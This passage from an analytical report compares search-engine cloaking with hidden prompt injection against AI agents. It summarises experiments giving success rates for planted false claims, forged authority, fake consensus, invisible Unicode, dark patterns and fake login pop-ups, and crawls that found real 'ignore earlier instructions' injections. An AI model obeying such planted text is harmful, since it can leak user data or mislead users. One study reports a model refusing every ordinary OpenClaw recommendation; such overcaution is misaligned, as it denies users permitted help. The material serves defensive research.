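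The acceptable pages treated crawlers differently for ordinary technical reasons. Wu and Davison explained the next year, in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, that many sites put a session identifier in the links they send to people, to tell visitors apart, but leave it out for crawlers. Otherwise, the engine might register the page as changed on every visit. Other sites withheld advertising links from the crawler. This helped engines that counted a link as a vote for the page it pointed to, since a paid link isn't a genuine endorsement.

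Wu and Davison therefore separated two meanings of "cloaking". Syntactic cloaking is any difference between what a crawler and a person receive, and semantic cloaking is a difference in meaning that is likely to deceive the ranking algorithm. Alan Perkins had argued in a 2001 white paper that all cloaking based on the visitor's identity is spam, whatever the crawler gets, because its goal is always to manipulate rankings. This is close to the strongest reading of the visibility criterion, and it is practical because an engine can check for a difference without guessing at motives. But cloaking doesn't always aim to manipulate rankings. A site that drops session identifiers for crawlers isn't seeking a better position, and an engine that punished it would make its own results worse.

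The 2006 study gives a fair estimate of how many false alarms a search engine would have raised by treating every difference between the crawler's and browser's copies of a page as manipulation. It first filtered about 4.4 million pages from a large web directory, keeping the 364,993 where the crawler's copy contained more than a few words missing from the browser's. The researchers inspected a random sample of 400 of these and found that 52, about one in eight, were semantic cloaking. Many of the others had probably just changed between downloads, so the sample doesn't give a clean estimate of how often deliberate hiding is innocent.

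Their second step fetched two more copies of each candidate page and applied a classifier, trained on human-labelled examples, to 162 features of the pages. On the 400 inspected pages, 91.5% of the pages it flagged were semantic cloaking, and it found 82.7% of all the semantic cloaking. With only one copy of each kind, the share of flagged pages that were semantic cloaking fell to 77%. The researchers estimated that more than 50,000 pages in the directory, a little over 1%, used cloaking to deceive search engines.

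### Who was kept out

Wang and colleagues tracked cloaking from March to August 2011. Every four hours their system, Dagger, sent a new batch of trending searches to Google, Yahoo and Bing, and once a day it sent 230 searches related to pharmaceuticals. It then visited the top 100 results as a person clicking through from the search page, then as Googlebot, and then as a person going directly to the address, as the site's owner might. Dagger discarded the roughly 90% of pages whose copies were nearly identical. For the rest, it compared the visitor's version with the snippet, the excerpt a search engine shows under each result, and then compared the structure of the visitor's and Googlebot's versions.

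The rate of cloaking depended heavily on the search term. For trending terms in the first two months, cloaked pages averaged 1.11% of results on Google, 0.84% on Yahoo and 0.25% on Bing. For pharmaceutical terms, the averages were 9.4%, 7.7% and 4.0%. On Google, 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median drug search.

The third visit was the most informative for this question. About 35% of the cloaked results in one measurement came from sites that checked only the user agent, so any ordinary browser got the same page. Wang and colleagues found that these sites were mostly not malicious, although many took part in SEO that broke the engines' rules. Sites that also checked whether the visitor had clicked through from a search engine, and showed a different page to anyone who hadn't, were nearly always malicious. A site can have many honest reasons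 to treat a crawler differently from a person, but very few to show searchers a scam and the site's owner a normal page.

Wang and Ma (2006), in *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, had already described this arrangement, in which one spam address shows different pages to crawlers, to searchers and to people investigating it. Hackers would take over a respectable site, often a university's, to exploit its reputation, and use this technique so that the owner, who typed in the address or used a bookmark, saw nothing wrong. Attackers on image classifiers also hid their work mainly from people who could stop them.

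By 2016, cloaking software was being sold on underground forums. *Cloak of Visibility*, a study published that year by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, mostly at Google, examined how ten of these packages worked. The researchers had bought them at prices from $167 to $13,188. One came with a list of more than 50 million IP addresses to keep out, belonging to search engines, security companies, universities and hosting providers. The researchers then built a detector that visited each page three times as each of 11 different visitors, from phones, home connections, data centres and Google's own network.

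The researchers counted pages adapted to small screens or to a visitor's country as benign, so their detector had to learn to tell these from what the study calls blackhat cloaking. They trained it on about 75,000 popular sites, which they assumed to be benign, and about 20,000 storefronts for counterfeit luxury goods. It flagged 82% of the storefronts and 0.9% of the popular sites. An unsupervised version, which sorted pages by how their copies differed without labelled examples, flagged 61.1% of the storefronts and 9.7% of the popular sites.

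These figures fit into the last fraction of Bayes' rule, which measures how strongly a sign points to manipulation. The fraction is $0.611/0.097$, or about 6, for the unsupervised version and $0.82/0.009$, or about 91, for the trained detector. So a difference between copies was some evidence by itself, and roughly fifteen times as strong once the detector was trained to recognize which differences went with counterfeiting. Even with the trained detector, if only one page in a thousand were cloaked for bad purposes, a flagged page would have about a 1 in 12 chance of being one of them. The ratios are only rough, because some of the labels were wrong and popular sites are probably easier to clear than obscure ones.

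Invernizzi and colleagues ran the detector on 135,577 new web addresses. It classed 11.7% of search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of ads for health products and software as cloaked. The researchers chose those subjects because spammers favour them, so the rates don't apply to the web in general.

### What the rules forbid now

In its reissued guidelines, Google (2007) told site owners to avoid "hidden text or hidden links" and not to use "cloaking or sneaky redirects". Neither one-line rule included a condition about purpose, though each linked to a fuller explanation.

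Google's current spam policies define both cloaking and hidden text abuse partly by their purpose. Cloaking means showing crawlers different content from what people see "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". Hidden text abuse means placing content on a page "solely to manipulate search engines and not to be easily viewable by human visitors". A site owner who hides content for some other reason therefore breaks neither rule. Read literally, "solely" would also excuse text hidden for mixed purposes, although Google seems unlikely to accept that defence from a spammer.

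| Practice | Gap between people and the crawler | Google's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| White-on-white, off-screen or zero-size text | Visitors don't see it | Abuse, if its only purpose is to manipulate search engines |
| Keywords added only when a crawler asks | Visitors never receive them | Cloaking |
| Text that only screen readers can reach | Sighted visitors don't see it | Allowed, if meant to help people who use screen readers |
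| Tabs, accordions, sliders and tooltips | Visitors see it only after some action | Allowed |
| Text behind a paywall | Most visitors can't read it | Allowed, if Google gets what a paying reader gets and the site follows Google's guidance on free samples |
| Visible keyword stuffing | None | Abuse |

Google lists off-screen text as a form of abuse, but developers also commonly move text off the screen to provide it to people who use screen readers. Whether the same CSS is a violation or good practice depends on what the text is for. Google enforces the policy with automated systems and some human review, and presumably both have to infer the purpose from the content, since it can't be determined from the code.

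The policy doesn't mention prerendering, in which a server runs a page's scripts and sends the crawler the finished HTML, while a visitor's browser runs the scripts itself. But Google refers owners whose pages rely on JavaScript to advice on making them readable "without cloaking". A prerendered copy seems safe if it has the same content as the visitor's page, because the definition of cloaking requires different content. If the owner added keywords only to the prerendered copy, that would match one of Google's examples of cloaking.

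Most of the policy has nothing to do with hiding. Of the sixteen common spam practices it describes, only cloaking, hidden text and sneaky redirects (sending people somewhere other than the page the crawler indexed) are mainly about giving people and machines different things. The others include bought links, copied articles and mass-produced pages, which can all be in full view, so Google evidently doesn't think that manipulation of its rankings has to be hidden.

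In a report under the European code of practice on disinformation, Microsoft similarly says Bing's rules bar practices "intended to manipulate or deceive" its search algorithms, including cloaking. Bing has also gone further than Google in naming attacks on language models. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quotes a rule added that summer, barring site owners from publishing content that attempts prompt injection on the models Bing uses. The penalty was demotion or removal. The rule didn't mention hiding, so a visible note to AI assistants, like the one on Saxton's bin page, could break it as easily as hidden white text.

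Microsoft rewrote its Bing Webmaster Guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026), they now cover Microsoft's assistant Copilot as well as ordinary search. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft had expanded the prompt injection rule into a full section on "AI manipulation" and extended the keyword stuffing rule to language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses. Microsoft also dropped another crude proxy, the old rule that treated content as malicious simply for being machine-generated. The new guidelines object to large-scale content produced without oversight or quality control.

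Google's change is smaller. An older copy of Google's policy defines spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly". The current version adds attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". It doesn't specifically mention prompt injection, and its definition of cloaking still refers to rankings. A page that showed Google's crawler a false product comparison purely to get it into an AI answer would fit the general definition of spam better than the definition of cloaking. This probably makes little practical difference, since Google reserves the right to act against any spam it finds.

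Bing's new guidelines also explain how to give an AI system instructions that visitors won't see. Search Engine Journal reports that a site owner can keep a page's content out of Copilot's answers by putting a directive called NOARCHIVE in the page's metadata. Another directive, NOCACHE, limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. Browsers display neither, and a person asking Copilot a question won't usually learn that a directive affected the answer. Both directives meet every condition of the visibility criterion, yet Microsoft published them for site owners to use. A company might still use one to keep an embarrassing page out of Copilot's answers, but its hidden line would be the same as everyone else's, so one would have to look at the company's reasons to call that manipulation.

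### What changes when the reader is an agent

People who worked in search noticed early on that hidden prompts resemble keyword spam. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* compares the two and concludes that the trick no longer works on models, much as it stopped working on search engines. The comparison is reasonable for the hiding methods, since both use white text and off-screen text. It is less reliable for predicting whether hidden prompts will stop working, because two things that limited search spam are weaker or absent with agents.

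The first is a person who can see the deception. *Cloak and Dagger* describes a search for a television personality's Twitter account. The eighth result had a snippet with the right words, and Google's preview showed a page about her. Anyone who clicked on the link from a Windows computer landed on a fake antivirus scam. Even a searcher who had never heard of cloaking could see that this was the wrong page and report it. Google still uses such reports to improve its spam detection.

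Spammers couldn't hide the scam from visitors, because it made money only if people reached it. Wang and colleagues relied on this in their detection system, Dagger. Their ordinary crawls didn't come from Google's IP addresses, so a careful cloaker could tell that their Googlebot was fake. But whatever page the cloaker sent the fake Googlebot, he still had to send the scam to visitors, and Dagger could detect that the two didn't match. In a test on 20,000 cloaked URLs, more than half were checking for Google's network, and Dagger had still caught all of those.

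Cloakers tried to hide scams from people who might report them. Besides showing site owners the normal page, some showed the scam only on a person's first visit, so anyone who went back to report it found nothing wrong. People were therefore never fully reliable witnesses. Cloaked results also did damage before search engines acted. About 40% had left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results overall, but more than 80% of the pages were still cloaking after a week.

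Someone who writes a page to manipulate an agent may not need the agent's user to visit it. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a button with a hidden instruction that was saved in an assistant's memory and told it to recommend one cloud provider for large investments. The provider is fictional, but Microsoft reports numerous real attempts of this kind. A searcher who clicked on a deceptive result could see that the page wasn't what the result had promised. An agent's user gets a recommendation that reads like any other, and if she checks the source, she may find only an innocent page, especially if the site is cloaking and sends her the version meant for people.

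Software could detect cloaking by comparing the search engine's copy of a page with the one a visitor sees. Marc Najork patented a method in which a toolbar in people's browsers sends the search engine a signature of the page they saw. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that the search engine instead attach a short digest of its own copy to each result, so that the user's browser could make the comparison and warn her. An agent that runs in a browser already has the page's source and the rendered view, so it could compare them to find white text. That wouldn't reveal cloaking aimed at agents, because both versions would come from the page that the server prepared for the agent. The agent would need a second copy, fetched as an ordinary visitor, and some way of discounting normal changes, which is the problem that Wu and Davison started with. Researchers have since begun crawling the web to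 measure how often sites show agents different pages.

The second difference is what the machine does with the text. A ranking system scores words as evidence of what a page is about, so hidden keywords can at worst give a page a ranking it doesn't deserve, and the searcher still chooses what to click. An agent may treat a sentence as an instruction. The damage then depends on its tools, and an agent that can send email or spend money can do much more harm than a wrong ranking.

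Keyword spammers needed many words to appear in many searches. Wu and Davison argued that their detection method would hold up "as long as the spammers are ambitious", since a cloaker could get past the first filter only by adding very few keywords. An instruction to an agent can be a single sentence, which is less than many news pages change between visits. Comparing the sizes of the two versions of a page won't reveal much in that case, so a detector would have to consider what the extra words mean.

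Search engines also had leverage over spammers, who wanted to appear in their results. BMW needed to be in Google's results, so removal was enough to make it take down the offending pages. The same threat works on a shop that plants flattering text for Copilot to find. But an attacker who hides an instruction in an email, or in a comment on somebody else's site, has no search listing to lose.

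## Experiments on whether hiding is what sways an agent

Early search engines counted hidden words the same as visible ones, so hiding keywords worked. Language models may treat them differently. A model might follow hidden text less often if the page's code shows that it is hidden, or hiding might make no difference. The cleanest test would put the same sentence on the same page, visible in some trials and hidden in others, and compare the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does or says what the attacker wanted. Few researchers seem to have run that test. Most have compared hidden text with a different visible trick or studied only one of the two.

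Hidden text can be an attempt to manipulate even if it rarely succeeds. But if visible text sways agents more than hidden text does, screening pages only for hidden text will miss the more effective methods.

### Planting false recommendations in search results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. In its test, SearchGEO, an attacker publishes web pages to get an AI search agent to recommend a made-up product or service. The test has 44 questions, split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. One asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend an invented brand of pill.

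When the agent searched, a program intercepted the query and returned up to ten saved results from a real Google search, with one or three replaced by planted ones. The agent could search again before answering. Another model then judged whether the answer recommended the invented brand. A recommendation still counted if it included "consult your doctor".

Thirteen models answered every question under six kinds of attack and once with no attack. No model recommended an invented brand without an attack, so the planted content accounts for the successful attacks below.

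| What the attacker planted | Can a visitor see it? | Results replaced | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the agent | No | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claim | No | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search snippet only | In the search results, but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Page from a forged authority | Yes | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
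| Fake consensus of separate sources | Yes | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Sources that cite one another | Yes | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The last two attacks replaced three results, so they had more chances to influence the agent than hidden text did. Forged authority is the fair comparison because it replaced only the top result, as hidden text did. It used a visible page from an invented institution, with fabricated credentials and academic formatting. It succeeded in 81 of 572 trials, compared with 14 for hidden claims and 2 for hidden instructions. Forged authority succeeded more often than either kind of hidden text on eleven of the thirteen models, and all three attacks failed in every trial on the other two.

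Even this comparison changes more than visibility. The forged page looked like the work of a research institution, while the page with hidden text looked like a neutral guide that never mentioned the brand. Some of the difference may come from the forged page's apparent authority, or from the neutral text that the model could weigh against the hidden claim. The hidden text may also have been clumsy. In the published example, some of it is in a form field labelled as a hint for AI indexing, which could lead a cautious model to discount the text.

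Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted results shown to Gemini-3-Flash, the model against which the most attacks succeeded. The fake-consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged authority two or three times made little difference, as did moving the planted results down the list. The model seems to have responded to the number of apparently independent sources, as a person reading the same results might.

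The ranking also holds on a second score, which measured how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim compared with the same model's answer in the clean run. Among answers that didn't recommend the brand, 15.0% had shifted noticeably under the citation chain and 9.6% under forged authority, compared with 2.5% under hidden instructions and 2.7% under hidden claims.

The choice of model mattered more than the method of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented brand in 264 attacked trials, GPT-5.4-mini did so twice, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 83 times. The averages therefore depend on which models were tested. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the first drafts of the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have improved its score. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite some of the pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed, and Opus agreed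 with the judge on a sample of answers.

SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's page reaches the top of the results, so it can't show which method is easier to carry out. An unknown site that fakes a medical institute still has to rank well. An attacker who can hide a sentence on a page that already ranks well might prefer hidden text despite its lower success rate.

### The same hiding place with a different sentence

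The two hidden attacks in SearchGEO give a cleaner comparison. Both used the same visible page and hid a sentence using the same five methods: invisible Unicode characters, a block switched off with CSS, an off-screen element, a hidden form field and an HTML comment. They differed only in the hidden sentence. One was an instruction to AI systems to present the brand as an established option, and the other was a false claim that a study of 8,400 people had found the brand the most consistently effective.

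Gemini-3-Flash recommended the brand in 1 of 44 trials with the hidden instruction and 8 of 44 with the hidden false claim. Both were hidden in the same way, so hiding can't explain the difference. The counts are small, and Gemini-3-Flash stands out partly because it was the most extreme of thirteen models. But false claims also succeeded more often in the other twelve models, which together had one success for instructions and six for false claims in 528 trials each.

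Chen and colleagues think safety training explains the pattern. Developers train models to recognise and refuse commands that arrive in web content. A false report of a study contains no command to refuse, so a model may take it as evidence and reach the recommendation itself. If so, hidden text may do poorly in experiments in large part because attackers usually write commands in it.

A warning to the model had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues told three models to examine sources, look for independent confirmation and treat all web content as potentially hostile, using a defensive prompt based on advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On Gemini-3-Flash, the success rate of hidden claims fell from 18.2% to zero, but that of forged authority fell only from 27.3% to 25.0%, and that of the citation chain rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Such warnings can also reduce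 the success of visible attacks, though, as on MiniMax-M2.7, where the rate for forged authority fell from 25.0% to 4.5%.

One part of the study goes against the idea that hidden text is weak. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a skill, a kind of add-on, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and planted pages promoting skills that didn't exist. Hidden text succeeded in all four trials on GPT-5.4-mini and in three of four on GPT-5.5. Visible methods did about equally well. Across all methods, GPT-5.4-mini accepted an invented skill in all 26 trials and GPT-5.5 in 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had rejected nearly every invented product in the main test, possibly because it relied on existing information about supplements or password managers. It presumably had much less information about add-ons for a new assistant.

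Even with no planted pages, Claude refused to give a useful answer in all ten OpenClaw scenarios, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as an option. A model that rejects all content, hidden or not, will also pass a test of resistance to hidden text.

### When the code gives the hiding away

Chen and colleagues wrote their attacks for the experiment, while Khodayari and colleagues used 100 different instructions they had found on real websites. They had 13 models summarise the page each instruction came from, and gave every model each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They then checked each answer by hand to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

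| Format given to the model | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error | Followed it, among trials without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the tags stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to what each format preserves. In HTML, a white sentence keeps the styling that makes it white, and a comment keeps its comment markers. The model can take these as signs that the author didn't mean people to read the text. Stripping out the tags, as happened on Saxton's bin page, removes the signs. If this explanation is right, hiding text can work against the attacker, provided the signs reach the model.

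Errors exaggerate the gap but probably don't create it. Some HTML and raw responses were too long for the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Each trial that failed this way counted as one in which the model didn't follow the instruction, although it hadn't resisted anything. The last column of the table leaves those trials out, and the gap remains. It would remain even if the models in the failed trials had followed the instruction 8.0% of the time, the rate for small models on plain text. The figures would then be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still below 3.9%.

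Two other explanations are harder to exclude. A one-line instruction is a much smaller part of a long HTML file than of a page of plain text, so a model might overlook it there even if it were visible. The formats also differ in which carriers they include, so in some trials the model may never have received the instruction. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to compare visible and hidden versions of the same instruction in the same HTML.

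The rates may be low partly because nearly all the instructions used a familiar wording, telling the model outright to ignore its earlier instructions. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed them in 4.2% of trials across all formats. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in 0.6%. The closed models also pointed out the instruction in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for the small ones. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. The trials involved only summaries, so they provide little evidence about agents that can send email or spend money.

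Work on detecting hidden text in documents gives some support to the idea about traces. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that the usual practice of converting a PDF to plain text before checking it for attacks discards evidence, such as a font size or a position off the page. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, missed many of the instructions when it had only the extracted text. The researchers also had 973 pairs of files, each with an attacked and a harmless version of the same original. A detector that used both the file's structure and its words gave the attacked version the higher score in every pair.

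However, detectors that used only the structure did poorly on such pairs, so the traces of hiding weren't enough on their own to identify an attack, at least in this collection. A model trained only on the words scored perfectly, but further checks suggested that it had learned quirks of the generated text, so it is hard to say how much the traces of hiding added.

*Silent Egress* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like test of placement. It put instructions to leak data in a page's body, title, link text or metadata, and ran an agent on the small model Qwen2.5 7B. Of these places, only metadata is normally hidden from visitors. In 30 trials for each place, the agent sent data to the attacker's server 29 times for metadata and every time for the other three. It never did so in 120 trials with harmless pages. Whether people could see the instructions made no difference to this agent, but it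 obeyed them almost every time, so hidden text could not have done better than visible text.

### Invisible characters that need decoding

A model can receive hidden text without being able to read it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this with 30 trivia questions. Each contained an instruction to give a different answer, encoded in invisible Unicode characters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the questions with and without a tool for running Python code. In some conditions, the system prompt also told the model that the characters contained an instruction, or explained how to decode it. Graves graded 8,308 answers.

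With neither the tool nor a hint, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the code. With the tool and a full explanation, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and code, as the models wrote short programs to decode the characters.

Averaging these conditions makes the tool look more dangerous than it was without hints. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.8% without the tool to 49.2% with it, and GPT-5.2 from 0.1% to 20.6%, but those averages include the trials with hints. Graves acknowledges that someone who controls only a web page can't add decoding instructions to the system prompt. The relevant range for text planted on a page is therefore 0% to 11%. When the system prompt explains the code, a model that decodes the message is arguably doing what its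 developer seems to want.

These results show an ambiguity in the visibility criterion, which applies to content that an agent reads. All five models received the invisible characters, but without the tool they almost never followed the hidden instructions. Whether the content counts as "read" could therefore depend on whether the agent can run code, which the page's visitors can't know. The study didn't test the instructions in ordinary letters, so it can't show whether invisibility made the models more or less likely to follow them once decoded. The instructions were also harmless, and a model might refuse a dangerous one.

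### An extra problem on an algebra quiz

In most of these experiments, the hidden text asked the model to abandon its task or slant its answer. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes what happened when some of it looked like part of the job. He made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second file's text layer, which software can extract but a reader doesn't see, held several additions. They included a request for the AI system's provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, a line from *The Shining*, and a sixth problem:

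$$t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$$

Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete set of worked answers. Both correctly solved the hidden problem in the second file, giving 3 and 8, and noted on their answer sheets that the problem wasn't on the printed page. Neither carried out the signing request or reproduced the film line, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity.

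All of these additions were hidden in the same layer of the same file, so the assistants must have distinguished them by something other than visibility. The most likely explanation is that a sixth problem fitted a request for worked answers and the other additions didn't. Howard worries that the document enlarged the assignment without the user's permission, which is a real concern if the extra work costs money or involves private files. Here, though, the answer sheets disclosed where the problem came from. A teacher could produce the same file by accidentally leaving an old question in the text layer, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

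Howard recorded only one run for each assistant and file, four in all, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) has broader evidence that relevance matters. The study placed a hidden goal in the context of several recent models and recorded how often they used it. Every model used the goal far more often when its topic was close to the user's request. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro used it in more than 40% of their answers overall. In SearchGEO, the same Gemini model recommended the invented brand in only 2 of 44 trials with hidden claims and in none with hidden instructions. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that hidden text can still influence fairly recent models when it fits the task.

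### Pop-ups, false popularity and login prompts

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on dark patterns, a form of manipulation that is entirely visible. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a countdown timer for an offer that isn't ending or a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The researchers built 600 web tasks around such designs and collected another 100 from real sites. The agents worked from what was on the screen, and it was possible to avoid the trap in every task.

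On the tasks the researchers built, the dark patterns worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, and on people in 31%. When the researchers removed only the pattern from the page, the agents never ended up with the unwanted outcome and completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. On the real sites, the patterns worked on agents in 55% to 71% of attempts and on people in 33%.

People and agents also fell for different designs. Sneaking, in which the site adds a cost or a commitment that people may not notice, worked best on people, succeeding 54.5% of the time. False signs of popularity, such as dubious reviews, worked on people only 17.7% of the time, but on most of the agents they worked about nine times out of ten. Obstruction, which puts extra steps in the way of a choice unfavourable to the site, worked even more often on most of the agents. The agents were therefore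 most susceptible to designs that don't depend on anyone overlooking something, much as fake consensus worked better than hidden text in SearchGEO.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a lower average. Across six agents tested on four purpose-built websites, a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time. The most capable agents were among the most vulnerable, with rates of 72% for Skyvern and 69% for Browser Use. The rate for WebArena's agent was only 15%, mostly because it was bad at the tasks. In two thirds of its trials, it avoided the dark pattern but also failed the task, sometimes because it never reached the dark pattern. Most of the agents were more susceptible when they could see images of the page as well as its code.

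The roughly thirtyfold gap between these rates and SearchGEO's 2.4% for hidden claims does not show how much more effective visible manipulation is, because a pre-ticked box succeeds if the agent does nothing about it, while a hidden claim has to change what the agent recommends. Neither study of dark patterns included a hidden version of the same influence. Both used models that developers have since replaced, and it is unclear how far better models solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible, although somewhat fewer of their patterns worked on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o.

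A visible message can also get an agent to do something more harmful than buy an unwanted extra. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added to each a pop-up claiming that the visitor had to log in to continue. The pop-up had a close button, and the agents were given ordinary tasks such as finding or comparing information. Across 1,175 tasks and four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2), agents clicked through to the fake login page in 93% of trials and entered the user's private information, which was invented for the test, in 86%.

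Guo and colleagues refined the wording of each pop-up in advance. They tried candidates on GPT-4o, one of the four tested models, until it predicted a click both with and without a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. Real phishers could do the same, but this tuning makes the results a poor guide to how agents handle ordinary login prompts. This study also had no hidden version of the pop-ups. It does show that an attacker can take private data through an agent with a message that anyone looking at the screen could read.

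Hiding instructions can make them less effective against agents that work from images. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested instructions written into pictures at different sizes. The smallest text almost never worked, while medium text succeeded in 214 of 800 trials and the largest in 303. Blending the letters into the picture hid them well from people, but the success rate never exceeded 10%.

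## What crawls of the web find in hidden text

Experiments show which planted texts can sway an agent, but not what people actually put where visitors won't see it. Researchers have studied that by searching archives of the web and visiting sites under different names. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the prompt injections they confirmed were hidden from people. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found nearly 8,000 sites that sent AI systems messages in a place visitors don't look, but only 30 of those sites were attempting an injection. These results are compatible because the first study started from attacks and the second from hidden text. Judging a test based on hiding requires knowing how often hidden text is an injection, and that figure is much harder to find.

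### A search for override phrases

Khodayari and colleagues took most of their data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes an archive of the web. They searched about half of its October 2025 crawl, roughly 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers and record the responses.

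Many of the matches were false positives, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser, and kept the cases where the text worked as an instruction to a machine. In Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches as injections. These came from 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387 confirmed injections on 2,042 hosts.

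Just over half of the validated injections were in HTTP headers. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) cautions that this share is for the combined collection. Headers account for about 45% of the injections from Common Crawl but about 75% of those from the other two services. The researchers also accepted every header match without review, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. They are probably right, but this means that half of the collection received less scrutiny than the rest.

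The number of hosts is also a poor guide to the number of authors. An order to repeat a fixed string endlessly turned up on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM on 1,017. These are very probably the same thousand or so servers, so one piece of boilerplate would account for half of the hosts in the collection. Overall, 54 templates cover 95% of the injections.

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never draw, such as headers, comments and metadata. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. In January 2026 the researchers loaded those pages in Chrome and checked each element's size, colour and position. They classed 2,703 of the injections as hidden and 236 as visible. The remaining 1,669 had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load. The 87% combines the injections in places that browsers never draw with the 2,703 classed as hidden.

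That figure may be somewhat high. The checks counted some readable grey text as hidden, and they flagged 1,802 injections for lying outside the viewport, the part of the page that fits on the screen. If the software didn't scroll, it would have flagged ordinary text further down the page. The positions of the visible injections are consistent with this, since 69% were at the top left and hardly any were in footers. But even if people could read all 2,703 injections hidden by styling or position, 70% of the collection would still be hidden.

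### Sabotage, protection and bot detection

The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose:

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page or reuse this biography |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
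| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something unrelated |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite this page, or rank a job candidate first |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The counts add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. In one notice, a site owner attempts sabotage by ordering AI systems to return random numbers, and also asserts copyright by declaring that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean that a practice is widespread. Of the 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations, 542 demanded citations, and all but one of those seem to come from a single host.

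Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, reputation manipulation and data theft as offensive, and protection and bot detection as defensive. They don't report how many instructions of each kind were visible, but their totals show that at most 236 of the 4,093 protective instructions (less than 6%) were among those they confirmed as visible. Even if all 1,669 unchecked instructions were also protective and visible, more than half of the protective ones would still be hidden. So in this collection, being hidden doesn't distinguish offensive instructions from defensive ones.

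Someone trying to detect bots has a good reason to hide the test, because people who see it might follow it too. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a program is filling in applications can plant a hidden request to begin with a certain phrase. If an applicant saw the request and followed it out of politeness, the employer would mistake a person for a program. One notice of this kind asks human readers to disregard it, so its author evidently expected some people to see it. The employer is trying to learn who wrote the application, whereas a candidate who hides an order to rank him first is trying to corrupt the decision. An applicant who uses an AI agent might still object that the employer secretly influenced the agent.

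### What the search could not count

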